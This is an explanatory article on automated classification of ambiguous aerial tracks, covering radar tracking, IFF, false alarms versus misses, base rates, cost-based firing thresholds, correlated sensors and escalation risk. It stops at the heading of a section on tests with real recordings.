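# Automated classification of ambiguous aerial tracks and the risk of escalation

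## How an object in the sky becomes a track and gets a label

Automated classification of aerial tracks uses software to sort the objects that sensors detect in the air into categories such as bird, balloon, drone or airliner. Air-defence units, airports and military bases depend on it because their sensors pick up far more objects than a crew could inspect one by one. The system makes two kinds of error. A *false alarm* is a threat label on a harmless or friendly object. A *miss* is a real threat that gets no such label or that no sensor detects. A false alarm can lead to a missile being fired at an airliner, and a miss can leave an attack unopposed. Either error can contribute to *escalation*, an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether intended or not.

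Engineers wrote the sorting rules by hand in older air-defence systems, but newer software increasingly learns them from data. Few publicly documented mistakes involve this newer software, so most lessons from accidents come from other kinds of automation or from crews who had very little automation.

Labelling an object is one step in a longer sequence. In *Avoiding Fratricide*, the US Office of Technology Assessment (1993) divided an attack into detection, classification, the decision to attack and the attack itself, which together may take only a few seconds. The office concluded that correct information at any one of these steps could have prevented most friendly-fire errors, which the US military calls "fratricide". In air defence, software must also form a track before it can classify anything, someone must decide whether the object is friendly, neutral or hostile, and a report goes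 up to headquarters.

### From echo to track

Suppose a radar near an airport picks up a small object three kilometres away, a hundred metres above the ground, moving at 15 metres a second. Radar detects objects by the radio waves they reflect, and this object reflects little. In *A Review of Automatic Classification of Drones Using Radar*, Ahmad, Rogers and colleagues (2023) put the radar cross-section (apparent size to a radar) of the smallest drones at far less than 0.01 square metres. At low altitude, buildings also block the radar's line of sight, and cars add their own echoes.

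Slow flight also makes drones harder to detect. Radars traditionally separate aircraft from the ground by the Doppler effect, the shift in frequency of an echo from a moving object, and discard echoes with little shift. *A Variational Message Passing Framework for Multi-Sensor Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) notes that this filtering may fail to separate a drone from background clutter. A conventional airport radar can miss a drone flying below 10 metres a second almost entirely. A more sensitive radar can detect such drones, but it also detects many birds.

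Each detection is only a point recorded at one moment. A tracking program predicts where an object should be next, matches new detections to the prediction, and links the detections it attributes to one moving object into a *track*. Ahmad and colleagues, several of whom work for the defence company Thales, counted the tracks from Gamekeeper, a drone-detection radar that Thales makes. In 24-hour recordings at six sites in Britain and France, the radar covered a quarter-circle 7.5 kilometres in radius and formed between about 6,500 and 11,200 tracks an hour on average. At some sites the hourly count passed 15,000 at busy times. Nobody could confirm what each object was, but the heights, speeds and locations indicated that the tracks were real objects rather than noise, and that the great majority were birds, vehicles and other things that are not drones.

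Tracks also break when detections stop, which may happen when the object turns sharply or briefly flies at right angles to the radar beam and so shows no Doppler shift. The program may then open a new track, with a new number, for the same object, and whatever an operator had worked out about the object stays with the old number.

Losing a track's history can be more dangerous with larger aircraft. An airborne radar plane can sometimes follow a fighter from the moment it leaves an enemy airfield, which leaves little doubt about whose it is. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1993) describes how this certainty can be lost when the fighter closes with a friendly aircraft and their echoes merge, or when it passes behind a mountain. Once a separate echo reappears, the radar cannot show which aircraft came from the enemy field, so a previously correct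 identity can end up on the wrong aircraft.

### What kind of object it is

The track then goes to the *classifier*, the software that assigns it to a category, usually with a score. For a small object, the best clue is a rotor. Spinning blades add a faint pattern of extra frequencies to the echo, called the micro-Doppler signature, and a bird's wings produce a clearly different one. The echo from the blades is about thirty to a hundred times weaker than the echo from the drone's body, so it disappears first as distance increases. Plastic or carbon-fibre blades weaken it further, and air-conditioning units and roof fans produce patterns that can be mistaken for a drone's.

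Speed, height and size on radar help less, because birds and small drones overlap on all three. The shape of the path can distinguish them, since drones often fly between programmed waypoints while birds swoop, but this requires a long unbroken track and there is little time to collect one. In Ahmad and colleagues' example, a drone flying at 15 metres a second is 1.8 kilometres from an airport's approach path when the radar classifies it, which leaves controllers two minutes to warn aircraft.

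The score is also unstable. The same researchers ran three classifiers on the radar returns from one quadcopter of about 3.5 kilograms, one to two kilometres away. All three did reasonably well with a cut-off of 50 per cent, but their scores rose and fell during the flight as the quality of the returns changed. An operator who looked at the screen when the returns were poor would have had a much weaker case for "drone" than one who looked a few seconds later.

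Radar echoes from bigger aircraft contain more information, but not always the information a crew wants. The fan blades inside a jet engine change the echo in a way characteristic of that engine. This distinguishes fighters from transports fairly well, but it does not reliably distinguish military transports from civilian ones. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport use the same engine.

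Older systems label a track using criteria that people wrote down, such as a speed above a set limit, an altitude below one, or a heading towards the defended site. Anyone who disputes a label can trace it to the criterion behind it, and failures tend to come from situations the writers did not foresee. Newer systems use learned classifiers. Engineers assemble labelled recordings, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. These classifiers are weak on whatever the recordings left out. The gaps can be large because drones vary in size, design, rotor speed and angle to the radar, and reliable recordings of birds require either fitting the birds with transmitters or using cameras to confirm each one. Developers fill the gaps with simulated data.

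Learned models are also harder to inspect. *Classification and detection of multiple UAVs using rational Gaussian wavelet neural networks* (2026), which describes a sound-based drone detector, argues that the parameters of deep networks have no physical meaning, which is a concern where safety is at stake. The line between rules and learned models is not sharp, though. One of the three classifiers in the quadcopter example was a decision tree, a set of if-then tests whose cut-offs come from training data rather than from an engineer. MITRE's *System and Methods for Implementing an Unmanned Aircraft Tracking System* (2025), a patent from a US research organisation, describes a system that represents each track as a point in a space with one dimension per attribute, then clusters the points to separate drones from birds.

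Other sensors can check the radar's result. Only radar covers wide areas at long range in all weather, so it is commonly used to point a camera at the object. A person may be able to recognise the object in the image, but shape can mislead too. *BirdRecorder's AI on Sky* (2025), which describes a bird detector for wind farms, reports that paragliders can pass for bird silhouettes under some viewing conditions. Microphones pick up rotor noise, and their main problem is interference from wind and background sound. *Securing the Skies* (2025), a survey of drone-detection methods, reports that radio receivers can use a drone's own emissions to detect it, identify it and even recognise its flight mode. These receivers cannot detect a drone that flies a stored route and transmits nothing.

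Similar drones are difficult to tell apart at long range. *μDopplerTag* (Yerushalimov and Vovchuk, 2026) proposes putting stickers on the blades to give each drone a distinctive radar signature. This depends on owners agreeing to attach the stickers, which an attacker has no reason to do.

### Whose it is, and what silence means

A classifier's label, such as "drone" or, for a larger echo, "fighter", does not indicate who owns the object. During the 1991 Gulf War, allies and enemies flew some of the same types of aircraft, and small drones bought by friendly forces can be identical to those an enemy uses. *Identification*, the decision whether an object is friendly, neutral or hostile, therefore needs a different kind of evidence.

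Much of the information used to label a track comes from identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder, a small onboard radio, answers automatically. The interrogator sends the query as pulses at 1,030 megahertz in the direction of the radar beam, and the transponder replies at 1,090 megahertz. The spacing of the query pulses sets the mode, which determines the kind of reply. Airliners share one of the military modes, in which the reply is one of 4,096 codes that air traffic control uses to identify the flight, and most also report their altitude. Military aircraft also have an encrypted mode, in which the transponder ignores any query without a valid code, so an enemy cannot easily trigger a reply that reveals the aircraft's position.

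A valid encrypted reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one proves very little. The IFF set may have failed or hold the wrong codes, an enemy may be jamming the signal, or the crew may have switched it off. Experienced pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that in the Vietnam War they turned off their IFF as soon as they entered enemy airspace, for fear that queries, even friendly ones, would trigger a reply and give them away. Many small friendly drones have no IFF, and neither do birds. Also, when one side controls the sky, an unidentified aircraft picked at random is probably one of its own.

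For these reasons a crew needs both a "lack of friendly" and a "positive hostile" before it can engage, in the words of a source quoted by Asia Times. The newer Mode 5 system can reduce the uncertainty somewhat. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, it has a feature that sends a last query before weapons release and can get a reply even from a transponder in standby. An aircraft with a broken transponder, or without one, still won't reply.

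A reply can also make a hostile aircraft look friendly or civilian. An enemy may record or guess a valid reply, and the civilian modes are unencrypted, so an aircraft can transmit an airliner's code. Controllers can compare the track with filed flight plans, which show what to expect, where and when. A match supports the civilian explanation, but a mismatch may only mean that a flight was delayed or diverted, or that the pilot of a light aircraft filed no plan.

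### Intent, the decision to fire and the report

The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) separates combat identification into three levels: whether the target is friend, foe or neutral; the type of platform; and the target's intent. Most of the classifiers described above address only the type, and often only whether the object is a drone. Knowing an object's type or allegiance does not establish its intent. An enemy aircraft may be lost or fleeing, and a civilian drone over a runway may belong to a hobbyist or to someone who wants to close the airport.

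Some software tries to infer intent, for instance by estimating early whether a drone's path leads to a prohibited zone. Ahmad and colleagues also suggest that a payload would be a strong indicator of malicious intent. That seems overstated, since a drone delivering a parcel also carries a payload.

In practice, people often use a rule to decide whether an object is hostile. The *rules of engagement*, the orders that govern when a unit may fire, determine among other things whether an ambiguous target counts as friendly until proven hostile or hostile until proven friendly. Commanders may close a strip of airspace to all friendly aircraft, so that a missile battery can treat anything inside it as hostile. The label then depends on the object's position, not on its shape, engine or rotors. In the Gulf War, commanders took the opposite approach and kept Patriot missile batteries on permanent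 hold against aircraft. The batteries shot down no friendly planes, despite many violations of the army's air-defence areas, but they contributed essentially nothing to defence against aircraft.

A hostile identification does not by itself authorise an *engagement*, the use of a weapon against the track. US commanders can let a unit prepare its weapons while reserving the decision to fire for a higher level, partly to prevent a junior unit from escalating by accident. Some systems, including Patriot and the Aegis system on warships, can assign identities automatically. This saves time when the sky is crowded, but it removes a chance for someone to catch a mistake.

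Information moves both up and down the chain of command. In the U.S. Air Force structure, a control and reporting centre detects, tracks and identifies aircraft in its sector, directs fighters and air-defence artillery, and reports to the air operations centre above it. In the early 1990s, Patriot batteries depended on higher levels for positive identification of hostile aircraft, and saturated data networks could delay that identification in a large battle. Stations with different software may also display different identity information for the same track.

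So headquarters may see the small object near the airport as a single symbol, with no sign that its track broke or that its score rose and fell. Because the response to a declared drone can be as drastic as closing the airspace, Ahmad and colleagues want classifiers to pass on a confidence score for every category. A command centre could then handle an uncertain drone detection differently from a clear one.

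## The arithmetic of false alarms, misses and rare threats

The system reports a threat only when a track's confidence score passes a *threshold*. Engineers or commanders choose this threshold, and their choice determines how many false alarms and misses a given classifier will produce. The usual way to reason about the choice is signal detection theory, which radar researchers had largely worked out by the mid-1950s. Because real attacks are rare, a classifier with excellent test results can be wrong about most of the tracks it labels as threats.

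### Two overlapping curves

Suppose testers run a classifier on thousands of tracks whose true identity they know, and plot the scores. Harmless tracks cluster at low scores and hostile tracks at high scores, but in practice the two groups overlap, as they do for birds and small drones. Because of this overlap, any threshold for flagging tracks as hostile will leave some harmless tracks above it and some hostile tracks below it. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless tracks that score above the threshold, and the *detection rate* is the share of hostile tracks that do. The remaining hostile tracks are *misses*.

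Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve runs from never reporting a threat, which gives no false alarms and no detections, to always reporting one, which catches every threat and flags every harmless object.

*EchoHawk* (Shulman, 2026) gives three points on such a curve for a program that recognises drones from one-second sound clips. The program found 72 per cent of the drone clips at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, 88 per cent at 5 per cent and 92 per cent at 10 per cent. Which setting is best depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A neural network trained on the same sounds found 94 per cent at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, so its curve is higher. Better models, better sensors and longer observation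 can raise the curve, whereas changing the threshold only selects another point on it.

Reducing false alarms can also sharply reduce detection. *Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection* (Upadhyay, Paudyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for the radio link between a drone and its handheld controller. The detector often reported a drone when only a controller was switched on. A stricter rule cut this error from 35 to 5 per cent of controller-only scans, but detection of real links fell from 90 to 40 per cent. The stricter rule also allowed a third answer, "defer", which it gave for 42 per cent of all scans. Deferring is often sensible, but somebody still has to deal with the deferred tracks.

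### Ten threats in ten thousand tracks

Suppose a site records 10,000 tracks, of which 10 are real threats. The *base rate*, the share of tracks that are real threats, is then 0.1 per cent. Suppose also that the classifier catches 98 per cent of threats and has a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent.

The classifier flags an average of 9.8 of the 10 hostile tracks and 2 per cent of the 9,990 harmless ones, which is about 200. Only about 10 of the roughly 210 alerts are real, so the *precision*, the share of threat labels that are correct, is 4.7 per cent. The example is generous because the classifier separates hostile tracks from harmless ones directly, whereas most real classifiers report only the type of object.

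If the same classifier, at the same threshold, faces a raid in which half of the 10,000 tracks are hostile, it flags 4,900 of the 5,000 attackers and 100 of the 5,000 harmless tracks, so its precision is 98 per cent. Operators who carried their habits from peacetime to a raid, or back again a month later, would therefore misjudge the alerts, dismissing real attackers in the raid or trusting false alarms in peacetime.

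Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer in one line when written with odds:

odds after the alert = odds before the alert × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often hostile tracks produce a given piece of evidence than harmless ones do. For an alert, it is 98 divided by 2, or 49. The odds that a track is hostile are 1 to 999 before the alert. The alert multiplies them by 49, which makes them 49 to 999, a probability of 4.7 per cent, so the track is still probably harmless.

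Overall accuracy does not show any of this. The classifier is 98 per cent accurate in both cases, and a program that called every track harmless would be 99.9 per cent accurate in the first. Ahmad and colleagues warn that if a drone radar raises an alarm for 0.1 per cent of 8,000 harmless tracks an hour, the crew gets eight false alarms an hour, even though the accuracy figure looks fine. Computer security has the same problem, because attacks are a tiny fraction of network traffic. Erbacher (2022) complains in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the field has known this since 2000 and still lacks a clear idea of how low a "low" false-alarm rate has to be.

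The table shows how low for the air-defence example. Its figures come from assuming that the two humps are bell curves of equal width, spaced so that one threshold gives the example's 98 and 2 per cent, and then moving the threshold.

| False-alarm rate | Threats caught, of 10 | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10.0 | 1,500 | 0.7% |
| 2% | 9.8 | 200 | 4.7% |
| 0.1% | 8.5 | 10 | 46% |
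| 0.01% | 6.5 | 1 | 87% |

For an alert to be about as likely right as wrong, the false-alarm rate has to fall to roughly the base rate, one in a thousand. At that rate, the classifier misses more than one of the ten threats. The setting in the last row lets a third of the attackers through without a label, so it is less attractive than it looks. Real score distributions seldom have such tidy tails. The far tail of the scores for harmless tracks, which includes the occasional glider or flock of geese, matters most here and is the hardest part to measure.

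### How sure a crew must be before it fires

An alert can simply prompt someone to point a camera at the object, and for that a precision of 5 per cent may be perfectly acceptable. Firing is different. Let p be the probability that a track is hostile, given all the evidence. A crew that fires is wrong with probability 1 − p and pays C_FA, the cost of a wrongful engagement. A crew that holds fire is wrong with probability p and pays C_miss, the cost of letting an attacker through. Counting correct decisions as costless, firing has the lower expected cost when

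(1 − p) × C_FA < p × C_miss

and rearranging gives the rule

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

If shooting down a harmless aircraft is ten times as bad as missing a real threat, the crew should fire only when p, the probability that the track is hostile, exceeds 10/11, or about 91 per cent. If a miss is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The higher threshold might suit a battery beside a busy civil air route, and the lower one might suit a warship whose crew believes a missile is on its way.

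An alert that is correct 4.7 per cent of the time falls below both thresholds. Even a crew that considers a miss ten times as bad as a mistaken shot should not fire on this classifier's label alone. The label would be enough only if a miss were more than twenty times as bad.

The rule can also be written in terms of the evidence itself. Fire when

likelihood ratio > (harmless tracks / hostile tracks) × (C_FA / C_miss)

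Suppose there are 999 harmless tracks for every hostile one. If a wrongful shot is ten times as bad as a miss, a hostile track must be about 10,000 times as likely as a harmless one to produce the observed evidence to justify firing. If a miss is ten times as bad as a wrongful shot, the required ratio is about 100. In the raid, where hostile and harmless tracks are equally common, the required ratios are 10 and 0.1, and an alert with a ratio of 49 exceeds both.

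Precision is also an average over every track above the threshold, and tracks just above it are much less likely to be hostile than that average. In the bell-curve version of the example, the 2 per cent threshold sits where the two curves cross. A hostile track and a non-hostile one are equally likely to score exactly there, so that score is no evidence either way, and the chance that the track is hostile is still one in a thousand. A track with a much higher score may be almost certain to be hostile. If the system passes on only the label, both tracks appear as the same "threat" symbol.

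If the crew applies the cost rule to individual scores and treats a wrongful shot as ten times as bad as a miss, it engages about four of the ten attackers and, on average, fewer than 0.1 harmless tracks per 10,000. If it treats a miss as ten times as bad as a wrongful shot, it engages about eight attackers and seven or eight harmless tracks. The second policy is correct under that weighting, but the crew still shoots at nearly one harmless object for every attacker it engages. People who object to that outcome are disputing how bad each error is, which the formula cannot determine.

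Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, worked the rule out for air defence at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon. His hypothetical system combines four sources: an IFF query, a device that recognises aircraft types, a visual sighting and reports from a data network. Each source has a few possible outputs, which gives 54 combinations. There are about 10^16 ways to choose which of these should count as hostile, too many to compare. Ralston instead ranks the combinations by likelihood ratio and counts them as hostile until the ratio falls below the cost-based threshold.

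In Ralston's invented example, friendly aircraft fail to reply to IFF 40 per cent of the time and hostile ones 90 per cent, so silence multiplies the odds of "hostile" by only 2.25. If every source points to an enemy, the combined ratio is 270. When 90 per cent of aircraft are friendly, Ralston's penalties for errors require a ratio of 81 to label an aircraft hostile, and the system applies that label to 13 per cent of enemy aircraft and 0.06 per cent of friendly ones. When 99 per cent are friendly, as might happen after several days of a successful air campaign, the required ratio rises to 891. No combination of evidence can reach that ratio, so the system that minimises expected penalties never labels anything hostile. This is a reasonable argument for keeping batteries on hold when one side controls the sky, as commanders did with Patriot in 1991.

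Ralston's system also has three labels between "hostile" and "friend", such as "unknown, assume enemy". The harm from withholding the hostile label therefore depends on what the crew does instead. If the crew can follow the track and prepare a weapon, C_miss is smaller than if it can only ignore the object, so firing requires a higher probability that the object is hostile.

Bodenmüller's *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* describes a standard military process that naval and ground-based air defences already run. The software combines the sensor reports with an expected mix of forces, then weights the resulting probabilities by a table of losses, one for each pairing of label and true identity. It proposes the label with the lowest expected loss. When the alert state changes from peace to tension, the software switches to another loss table. An aircraft can therefore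 receive a more hostile label without any new information about it. This is consistent with the rule, since the losses may really have changed, but an officer could easily mistake the new label for new evidence.

### When a second sensor helps

Suppose the site adds a second sensor with the same 98 per cent detection rate and 2 per cent false alarm rate, and the crew counts a track as a threat only if both sensors flag it. If the sensors' errors are independent, the second sensor also flags 2 per cent of the 200 false alerts, leaving 4, and 98 per cent of the real ones, leaving 9.6. Precision rises from about 5 per cent to 71 per cent.

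If half of the first sensor's false alarms also trigger the second, because both respond to the same feature of the same object, about 100 false alerts remain alongside the 9.6 real ones, and precision is only about 9 per cent. The crew sees the same two green lights as it would if the sensors' errors were independent, but an independent confirmation multiplies the odds that an alert is real by 49, while this one multiplies them by only about 2.

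A second check can repeat the first one's error. A large soaring bird may resemble a fixed-wing drone both on radar and to a camera. A second radio receiver would probably also mistake Upadhyay and colleagues' idle controller for a drone, and rescanning with the first would help little. Ralston points out that an identity received over a data network may be based on an earlier visual sighting or electronic query, so a crew that counts it alongside its own query may be counting similar evidence twice. Bodenmüller prefers that stations exchange the underlying sensor evidence, because a station that receives only a final label can't tell what the label is based on.

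Software can make the same mistake as a crew. Ralston's example and the process Bodenmüller describes both multiply likelihoods, which is correct only if the sources are independent given the object's identity. Maurer, writing about target selection in missile defence, cautions that performance may degrade when a system treats strongly correlated measurements as independent. The typical result is overconfidence. The software would report 71 per cent when the correct figure is 9 per cent. Ralston left partial correlation for further research.

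Requiring two independent sensors to agree lowers detection from 98 to 96 per cent, and requiring a third to agree lowers it to 94. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), a mathematical study, finds a similar limit in systems that flag people by matching attributes. Requiring more matches quickly removes innocent people, but real targets also begin to fail the test, and precision can level off. Operators worried about misses might prefer to raise an alert when either sensor fires. Detection then rises to 99.96 per cent, but false alerts nearly double to about 400 and precision halves to 2.5 per cent.

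More sensors also create more chances to count one event twice. In *Remarks on Warning System Specifications and Structures*, Turner (1969) studied hypothetical networks for detecting a missile attack on the United States. Turner showed that false warnings can exceed the expected rate by a considerable factor if the software fails to recognise that two detections come from one event. A similar error could occur in air defence when a track breaks and returns under a new number, because one misidentified bird would then look like two suspicious objects.

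### How small risks add up

Most false alerts end harmlessly because somebody checks. Suppose the 10,000 tracks are a month's traffic, so that the site gets 200 false alerts a month, and suppose the checks fail only once in 1,000 times, with the result that the crew fires on a harmless object. (A drone radar like the one Ahmad and colleagues describe can form 10,000 tracks in about an hour, so for such a site this is a very mild case.) The chance of no mistaken shot in n alerts is 0.999 multiplied by itself n times, and the chance of at least one is

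1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

If a crew handles 999 in 1,000 false alerts correctly, the chance that it will fire on something harmless at least once is 18 per cent over a month of 200 alerts and 91 per cent over a year of 2,400.

To hold the yearly risk to 1 per cent at this volume, the checks could fail no more than about once in 240,000 alerts. No one could verify that rate by watching crews at work, since even one failure would be expected only once a century. A reduction in the number of alerts is easier to measure. Moving to the 0.1 per cent row of the table would cut false alerts to about 10 a month and the yearly risk to 11 per cent, but at least one more attacker would be missed each month.

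The calculation assumes that every alert carries the same risk, which is surely wrong, but unequal risk need not lower the yearly chance of a mistaken shot. If the entire year's risk fell in a single tense month, with a chance of 12 in 1,000 per alert and none in the other eleven months, the yearly chance would still be 91 per cent. Any mistaken shot would then come in the month when the other side was most inclined to read it as deliberate.

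Analysts of nuclear warning took up similar questions in the 1980s. After six false alarms between 1978 and 1980 at NORAD, the North American air-defence command, Marsh (1985) modelled the US missile-warning system in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*. Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985) compared four policies, from launching on warning to waiting for the first impact, and proposed a way to calculate the probability, under each, of an accidental strike and of being unable to respond because the command system had failed. Their threshold is a rule about when to act, and it trades one error for the other much as a classifier's threshold does. In air defence, the equivalent is the rate at which alerts lead to shots, which depends far more on people and procedures than on the classifier.

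### What the model leaves out

Applying the rule for firing requires four inputs: the base rate, the likelihood ratio, the harm from a false alarm and the harm from a miss. Crews seldom know any of them well, and they know the base rate least well. The worked example assumes ten hostile tracks in 10,000. If there is only one, precision falls to 0.5 per cent, and if there are a hundred, it rises to 33 per cent. An intelligence officer could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction and have no way to find out, because a site may go years without an attack. A warning of an imminent raid raises the assumed base rate, which lowers the amount of evidence required to fire, so a mistaken warning can lead a crew to fire on too little evidence.

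The score on the screen can be used as p only if the classifier has good *calibration*, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often the label is right. Calibration on one mix of tracks does not carry over to another. Suppose a classifier is trained on equal numbers of threats and harmless objects, and its scores are perfectly calibrated on that mix. A score of 90 per cent there means odds of 9 to 1 that the track is a threat. At a site with one threat in a thousand tracks, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of less than 1 per cent. Software can correct for this if someone supplies the true base rate.

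Some developers add a separate measure of the model's uncertainty, hoping it will expose false alarms. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) tested one on a drone detector. Among confident detections, where a decision to fire would arise, the measure ranked errors no better than the ordinary detection score did. Its apparent usefulness overall came mainly from picking out easy errors that already had low detection scores.

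The model also assumes that a crew must fire now or never, but crews can often wait a few seconds for a better radar return or another IFF query. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) models an analyst who repeatedly decides whether to raise the alarm or wait for another signal, given the lead time that a response needs. The paper applies this model to the days before Pearl Harbor and concludes that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which analysts at the time misread. In the paper's model, waiting is worth the risk while new signals could still change the decision and enough time remains to act on it. That may allow one or two more looks at a drone two minutes from a runway, and perhaps none at a fast missile.

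Costs are even harder to estimate, because C_FA includes the other side's response. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational opponents could be driven to war by each one's fear of the other's fear. In the version in *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) found that this need not happen. If both sides know the basic chance that the other will attack irrationally, either that chance alone justifies striking first or both hold back, and fear of the other's fear does not add to the incentive to attack.

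The result changes once each side relies on an imperfect warning system, which may mistake a seagull for an attacking plane or the reverse. A side that feels more threatened lowers its threshold for attacking, which makes a mistaken attack more likely. This puts the opponent in greater danger, so it lowers its own threshold. Suppose each side raises its risk of a mistaken attack by half of any rise it sees in the other's. An initial rise of one percentage point then settles at about 1.3 points on the first side and 0.7 on the second. If each side responds more than one for one, the increases do not settle. Schelling noted that an alert opponent is also harder to surprise, which reduces the gain from striking first and could slow this process.

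Schelling's mechanism requires only two armed sides that watch each other and adjust, so it can also apply to air defence. He had nuclear bombers in mind, whereas an air-defence battery that fires on one aircraft has not started a war. Still, a crew that considers only its own losses when setting its threshold ignores the risk it creates if the other side's crews become quicker to fire in response.

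Finally, an adversary can change the mix of objects. A false-alarm rate is an average over the harmless objects the testers included. Upadhyay and colleagues first trained their detector only on drones linked to a controller and ordinary background radio traffic. It raised no false alarms in 20 background scans but wrongly confirmed a drone in 30 of 60 scans of a controller with no drone in the air. An adversary could exhaust a site's crew by leaving a few cheap controllers switched on nearby. These tests were indoors at a distance of about two metres, so the exact rates may not carry over to an airfield, but testing on background traffic alone would not have revealed the weakness. Turner worried about the same tactic in missile warning, where deliberate false signals would make real warnings less credible.

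The detection rate is also an average. *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (2026) describes a hypothetical city that buys a drone radar tuned on fixed-wing drones, the only kind the city has faced. The radar performs well until an attacker uses drones with rotors. Relying on base rates can also help an attacker. Ahmad and colleagues suggest requiring a higher score near busy roads, where most slow, low tracks are vehicles. They concede that adversaries can exploit such assumptions, and an attacker who works out this rule could fly along the road to lower the chance of being detected.

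## How classifiers perform on recorded and trial data

The worked examples assumed values for a classifier's detection and false-alarm rates. Developers measure these rates on simulated flights, on recordings and, less often, in field trials. In published tests, classifiers label roughly 80 to 98 per cent of familiar objects correctly, but some do no better than guessing on a new recording or an unfamiliar drone. Very few published figures come from systems monitoring ordinary traffic day after day.

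### What the models learn from

Every tracking system already records how an object moves. A large aircraft holds its speed and direction for several seconds, whereas a small drone with rotors can stop or turn almost at once. Lydeard, Ahmad and Godsill (2025), in *Integrated Gaussian Processes for Robust and Adaptive Multi-Object Tracking*, build this difference into the tracker itself. Each type of object has a time scale, ℓ, over which its velocity persists, and the correlation between its velocities at two moments t seconds apart is

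exp(−t² / 2ℓ²)

Their example settings are 4 seconds for an airliner and half a second for a drone with rotors, which give correlations over one second of 0.97 and 0.14. The program classifies an object while following it by checking which setting fits the track better. If the track breaks, the new one may carry a wrong label until a stronger clue appears, such as a rotor's echo. The researchers' method for rejoining broken tracks reduced breaks by about 30 per cent on real radar data.

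The tip of a rotor blade moving at speed v shifts the frequency of a radar echo by up to 2v/λ, where λ is the wavelength. Kulhandjian and Aslanyan (2026), in *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification via 5G Micro-Doppler*, simulate a receiver that uses signals from 5G phone masts, with a wavelength of 8.6 centimetres. One of their drones, the DJI Phantom 4, has 12-centimetre blades. At 80 turns a second, the blade tips move at 60 metres a second and the shift reaches about 1,400 hertz.

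The pattern repeats each time a blade passes, which for this two-bladed rotor is 160 times a second. Birds beat their wings 3 to 12 times a second, so their pattern looks very different. The repetition rate also distinguishes some drones from each other. Kulhandjian and Aslanyan give 360 to 500 blade passes a second for a racing drone and 100 to 130 for a large six-rotor drone. But the range for a fixed-wing drone's propeller, 140 to 240, overlaps with the Phantom's 140 to 170.

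Sound classifiers use the pitch of a drone's hum, which comes from the same rhythm. Vehicles and generators also hum, and a drone is harder to tell from them at a distance because its higher overtones fade first. Radio classifiers use the shape of the signal. A control link that hops between channels produces scattered narrow peaks, while a video link fills a broad, flat band. Image classifiers may have very few pixels to work with. In the pictures from *BirdRecorder's AI on Sky*, the paper on the bird detector for wind farms, a bird of prey covers more than a hundred pixels at 300 metres but only a few at 800.

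### From a simulated flight to a label

Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026), in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, describe a classifier meant to help combat pilots. They had no public recordings to train it on, so they simulated 4,000 flights, 500 for each of eight types: bombers, airliners, fighters, air-to-air missiles, small civilian aircraft, small drones, and military and civilian helicopters.

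The program cuts each 20-second flight into one-second pieces. Each piece contains 50 readings of nine quantities: altitude, turn rate, radar cross-section, and velocity and acceleration in three directions. The program reduces each quantity to 11 statistics, such as its average, maximum and spread, so 99 numbers describe each second of flight.

Three classifiers then give each type a probability. Two use the 99 numbers, and the third, a network designed for sequences, uses the raw readings. The researchers trained them on 70 per cent of the flights, validated them on 10 per cent and tested them on 20 per cent. On single seconds of flight, the classifiers were right 81, 76 and 74 per cent of the time.

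The three classifiers were especially likely to confuse bombers with airliners and military helicopters with civilian ones. The program therefore has a shared label for each pair, such as "bomber or airliner". If a classifier finds both members of a pair about equally likely, or the classifiers disagree, the program moves much of the weight to the shared label. It also assigns some weight to "could be anything", depending on each classifier's error rate. Finally, it combines the three classifiers' results with those from earlier seconds and reports the label with the most weight.

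The new method of combining the evidence raised accuracy to 88 per cent. A *confusion matrix*, a table of true types against assigned labels, shows where the remaining errors are. A standard method mislabelled 475 one-second pieces of bomber flights, and the new method mislabelled 251. If the test flights were evenly divided among the types, the error rate for bombers fell from about 24 to 13 per cent.

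However, the scoring counts the label "bomber or airliner" as correct for either aircraft, so the 88 per cent is not the rate at which the program tells bombers from airliners. The shared label is sensible if the pilot can wait for more evidence, but before firing, the pilot most needs to know which of the two the aircraft is.

The simulation also makes this pair unusually hard to separate. It gives both aircraft a speed of 75 to 105 metres a second, which is close to an airliner's landing speed and less than half its cruising speed. The researchers drew the training and test flights from the same ranges, which they chose themselves, so the test cannot show whether those ranges are realistic.

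The program also labels tracks as hostile, suspicious or non-hostile, with 93 per cent accuracy. The labels it is scored against come partly from rules about whether the other aircraft is approaching the pilot's aircraft and pointing at it. The program receives the results of these rules as inputs, so the 93 per cent mostly measures how well it reproduces the researchers' definition of hostility rather than how well it identifies the intentions of anyone in the other aircraft.

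Under that definition, an airliner flying towards the pilot could also get the hostile label because the program was unsure what it was. A "bomber or airliner" track counts as a medium threat, and "hostile" includes medium threats on an attacking course. Noisy measurements also reduced accuracy more for intent than for type. At one intermediate noise level, accuracy fell from 87 to 82 per cent for type and from 93 to 81 per cent for intent.

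### Tests on real recordings

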